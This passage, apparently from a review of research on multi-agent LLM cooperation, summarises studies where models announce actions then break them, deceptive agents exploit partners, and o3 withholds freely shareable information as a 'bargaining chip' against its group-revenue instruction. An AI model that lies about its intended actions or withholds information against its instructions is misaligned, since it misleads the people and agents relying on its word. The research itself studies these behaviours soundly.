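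Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, then let models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of the same six games, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama-4-Maverick. The agents wrote a private plan before each announcement. The share of broken announcements ranged from zero for Claude in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group to 98.6 per cent for Llama in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. Where the rates were highest, the private plan described the switch away from the announced action in over 90 per cent of cases.

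Some models became more honest with experience. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly every announcement in the first round but fewer than one in ten near the end. The agents rated each other's trustworthiness after every round, so reputation may be part of the reason. The models did not necessarily contribute more, because an agent that announces it will give nothing, and then gives nothing, counts as honest. GPT-5.2 became less honest in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss to spare the others.

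Agents can cooperate almost fully even when they often break their announcements. In a game where five diners split a bill equally, each is tempted to order the expensive dish because the others share its cost. Llama agents kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each, almost the 3.00 they would have earned by cooperating fully. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often but ordered the expensive dish, and earned 2.00 each. Llama's announcement hardly ever changed, so the other agents could learn very little from it, and the messages probably don't explain why its groups cooperated.

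Mixing different models also led to unequal earnings, because some models treated an announcement as a commitment and others treated it as cheap talk. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

### Honest and deceptive speakers

Honest messages are especially useful when players make mistakes, because without them a listener cannot tell an accident from a betrayal. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B play a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which one action in ten was flipped at random. Their prompts made each agent neutral, benevolent or deceptive. Talk raised neutral agents' chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 0.09 to 0.22.

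Neutral agents broke only 1.1 per cent of their pledges to cooperate, while deceptive agents broke 84 per cent. Neutral agents' messages carried about half a bit of information about their next action, and deceptive agents' messages carried almost none. Deceptive agents did not benefit from lying in this game, since their partners could retaliate. When the agents could talk, a deceptive agent earned 1.69 per round against a neutral one, while two neutral agents earned 2.33 each.

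The researchers also built a four-player game much like Cleanup, in which each agent chooses between cleaning and harvesting apples. Here nobody can keep a free-rider away from the apples. The table shows rewards per round when one deceptive agent joined three others:

| The other three agents | Deceiver: silent, talking | Each of the others: silent, talking | Group total: silent, talking |
|---|---|---|---|
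| Benevolent | 3.76, 7.13 | 2.14, 1.38 | 10.18, 11.27 |
| Neutral | 3.92, 7.87 | 2.03, 1.21 | 10.01, 11.50 |

Talk roughly doubled the deceiver's reward and cut everyone else's by more than a third. The group's total reward still rose, so communication would have looked like a success if only collective reward had been reported. The result suggests that talk is riskier in a game like Cleanup than in a two-player game where the victim can retaliate. It doesn't show how often models would deceive on their own, since Tirapongprasert and colleagues instructed this one to deceive.

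### Withholding information that is free to share

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed almost all conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. The sender neither gained nor lost anything by sharing a piece, and the experimenters prompted every agent to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks, which served as the benchmark.

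The researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. The model only had to answer when requests were automatic, and only had to ask and submit its work when answers were automatic.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
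| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 was able to do the tasks but often withheld information from the other agents. In its private notes, it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although unconditional sharing was the best policy for the group. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled o3's output to about 49 per cent of the benchmark. Stating the best policy in the prompt doubled GPT-5 mini's output.

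The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 95 per cent of requests in normal play but did much worse when the requests were automatic. Simple unwillingness does not explain this, and the large number of requests may itself have changed the model's behaviour.

General ability and group performance were almost unrelated across the study's eight models, all from 2025. This is better evidence that capability does not ensure cooperation than that capability reduces cooperation. The sender is in a similar position to the informed agent in Yoshida and Taniguchi's experiment, which gained nothing by helping and did not learn to help. An instruction to help the group was enough to make some language models do so, but not others.

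### Talk and enforceable agreements

If models do not reliably do what they say they will, a system's designers can change the game to make cooperation more rewarding. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The study matched six models against each other in every combination: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3.

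In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
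| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract changes the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), suppose a contract requires a lone defector to pay 3 to the cooperator. Against a cooperator, a player now gets 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Against a defector, the player gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better in both cases.

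Tewolde and colleagues left cheap talk out of the mechanisms they tested because defecting remains the dominant choice whatever the players tell each other. That is correct as game theory, but it does not settle how language models behave, and other studies show that messages often change what they do. The study therefore has no score for cheap talk, and we cannot infer one from results for other models in games with different payoffs.

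In the two best mechanisms, the models communicated by proposing mediators or contracts and voting on them. In most of the games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Unlike cheap talk, the winning contract is enforced on everyone who accepts it. Repeated play recovered more than half of the possible gain without enforcement, though reputation did much worse when partners kept changing. Opponent shaping, which Piche and colleagues used to train language models that could talk, also relies on repeated play to make cooperation worthwhile.

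### Predicting the partner

Language models can also try to predict a partner's action without asking. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) has an agent predict what its partner will do and choose the action that best fits it. But the partner may be doing the same. Suppose two agents must use different doors and have just collided at the left one. If each predicts that the other will try the left door again, both go right and collide again. They succeed if only one adapts, so the method estimates how deeply the partner is reasoning and adjusts to that. A single message, "I'll take the left door", would solve this problem if the partner believed it.

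*ToM2Vec* (2026) trains an agent based on Qwen3-8B to predict a numerical summary of its partner's reasoning. The partner's actual reasoning is available only during training, and afterwards the agent has to generate the summary itself. The method also worked with partners the agent had not trained with, including a stronger proprietary model. The method resembles the model of other agents in Cleanup and Harvest, but it predicts the reasoning behind an action instead of the action alone.

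Models without such training have often done this poorly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a coordination benchmark where agents did well when they could rely on their surroundings and badly when they had to reason about a partner's beliefs. The best agent used GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, and scored about half the maximum, even with explicit steps for reasoning about its partner.

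Good results do not prove that a model is tracking its partner either. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which one player tries to match the other's choices. Against an opponent that favours one option, a player can do well just by counting the opponent's past choices.

Prediction is also of little use to an agent that doesn't act on it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in a game without messages. Six players paid into a shared pool and risked losing their savings if it fell short. Four of the models paid about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. None of the five consistently stopped contributing when scripted partners made any contribution a waste. Several could identify the more profitable strategy when asked, but hardly changed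 what they paid. Copies of one model may therefore cooperate by default, without relying on talk or prediction, although the prompt also hinted at an equal split.

In conversation, models may rely on what a partner says because they are bad at inferring its preferences. *Mind or Message?* (2026) examined 160 negotiations in which the agents nearly always reached a deal but lost 20.5 per cent of the available joint value. In 76.6 per cent of deals, they missed the best outcome on an issue where their interests matched perfectly. The agents predicted their partner's stated beliefs more accurately than the facts those beliefs were about, and their estimates of the partner's preferences shifted with their own stakes.

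None of these studies appears to compare messages with explicit prediction in the same social dilemma. An extra condition in Yao and colleagues' negotiation game comes closest, letting Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini see each other's projects before they talked. This gave each agent accurate knowledge of its partner's goals, which a good model of the partner would otherwise have to infer. Misunderstandings about the partner fell from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent of rounds, and efficiency rose from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent. But the agents abandoned agreements almost as often as before (13.8 per cent of rounds, down from 14.8) and found the best joint plan no more often. Because the agents could still talk, the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done with this knowledge and no messages.
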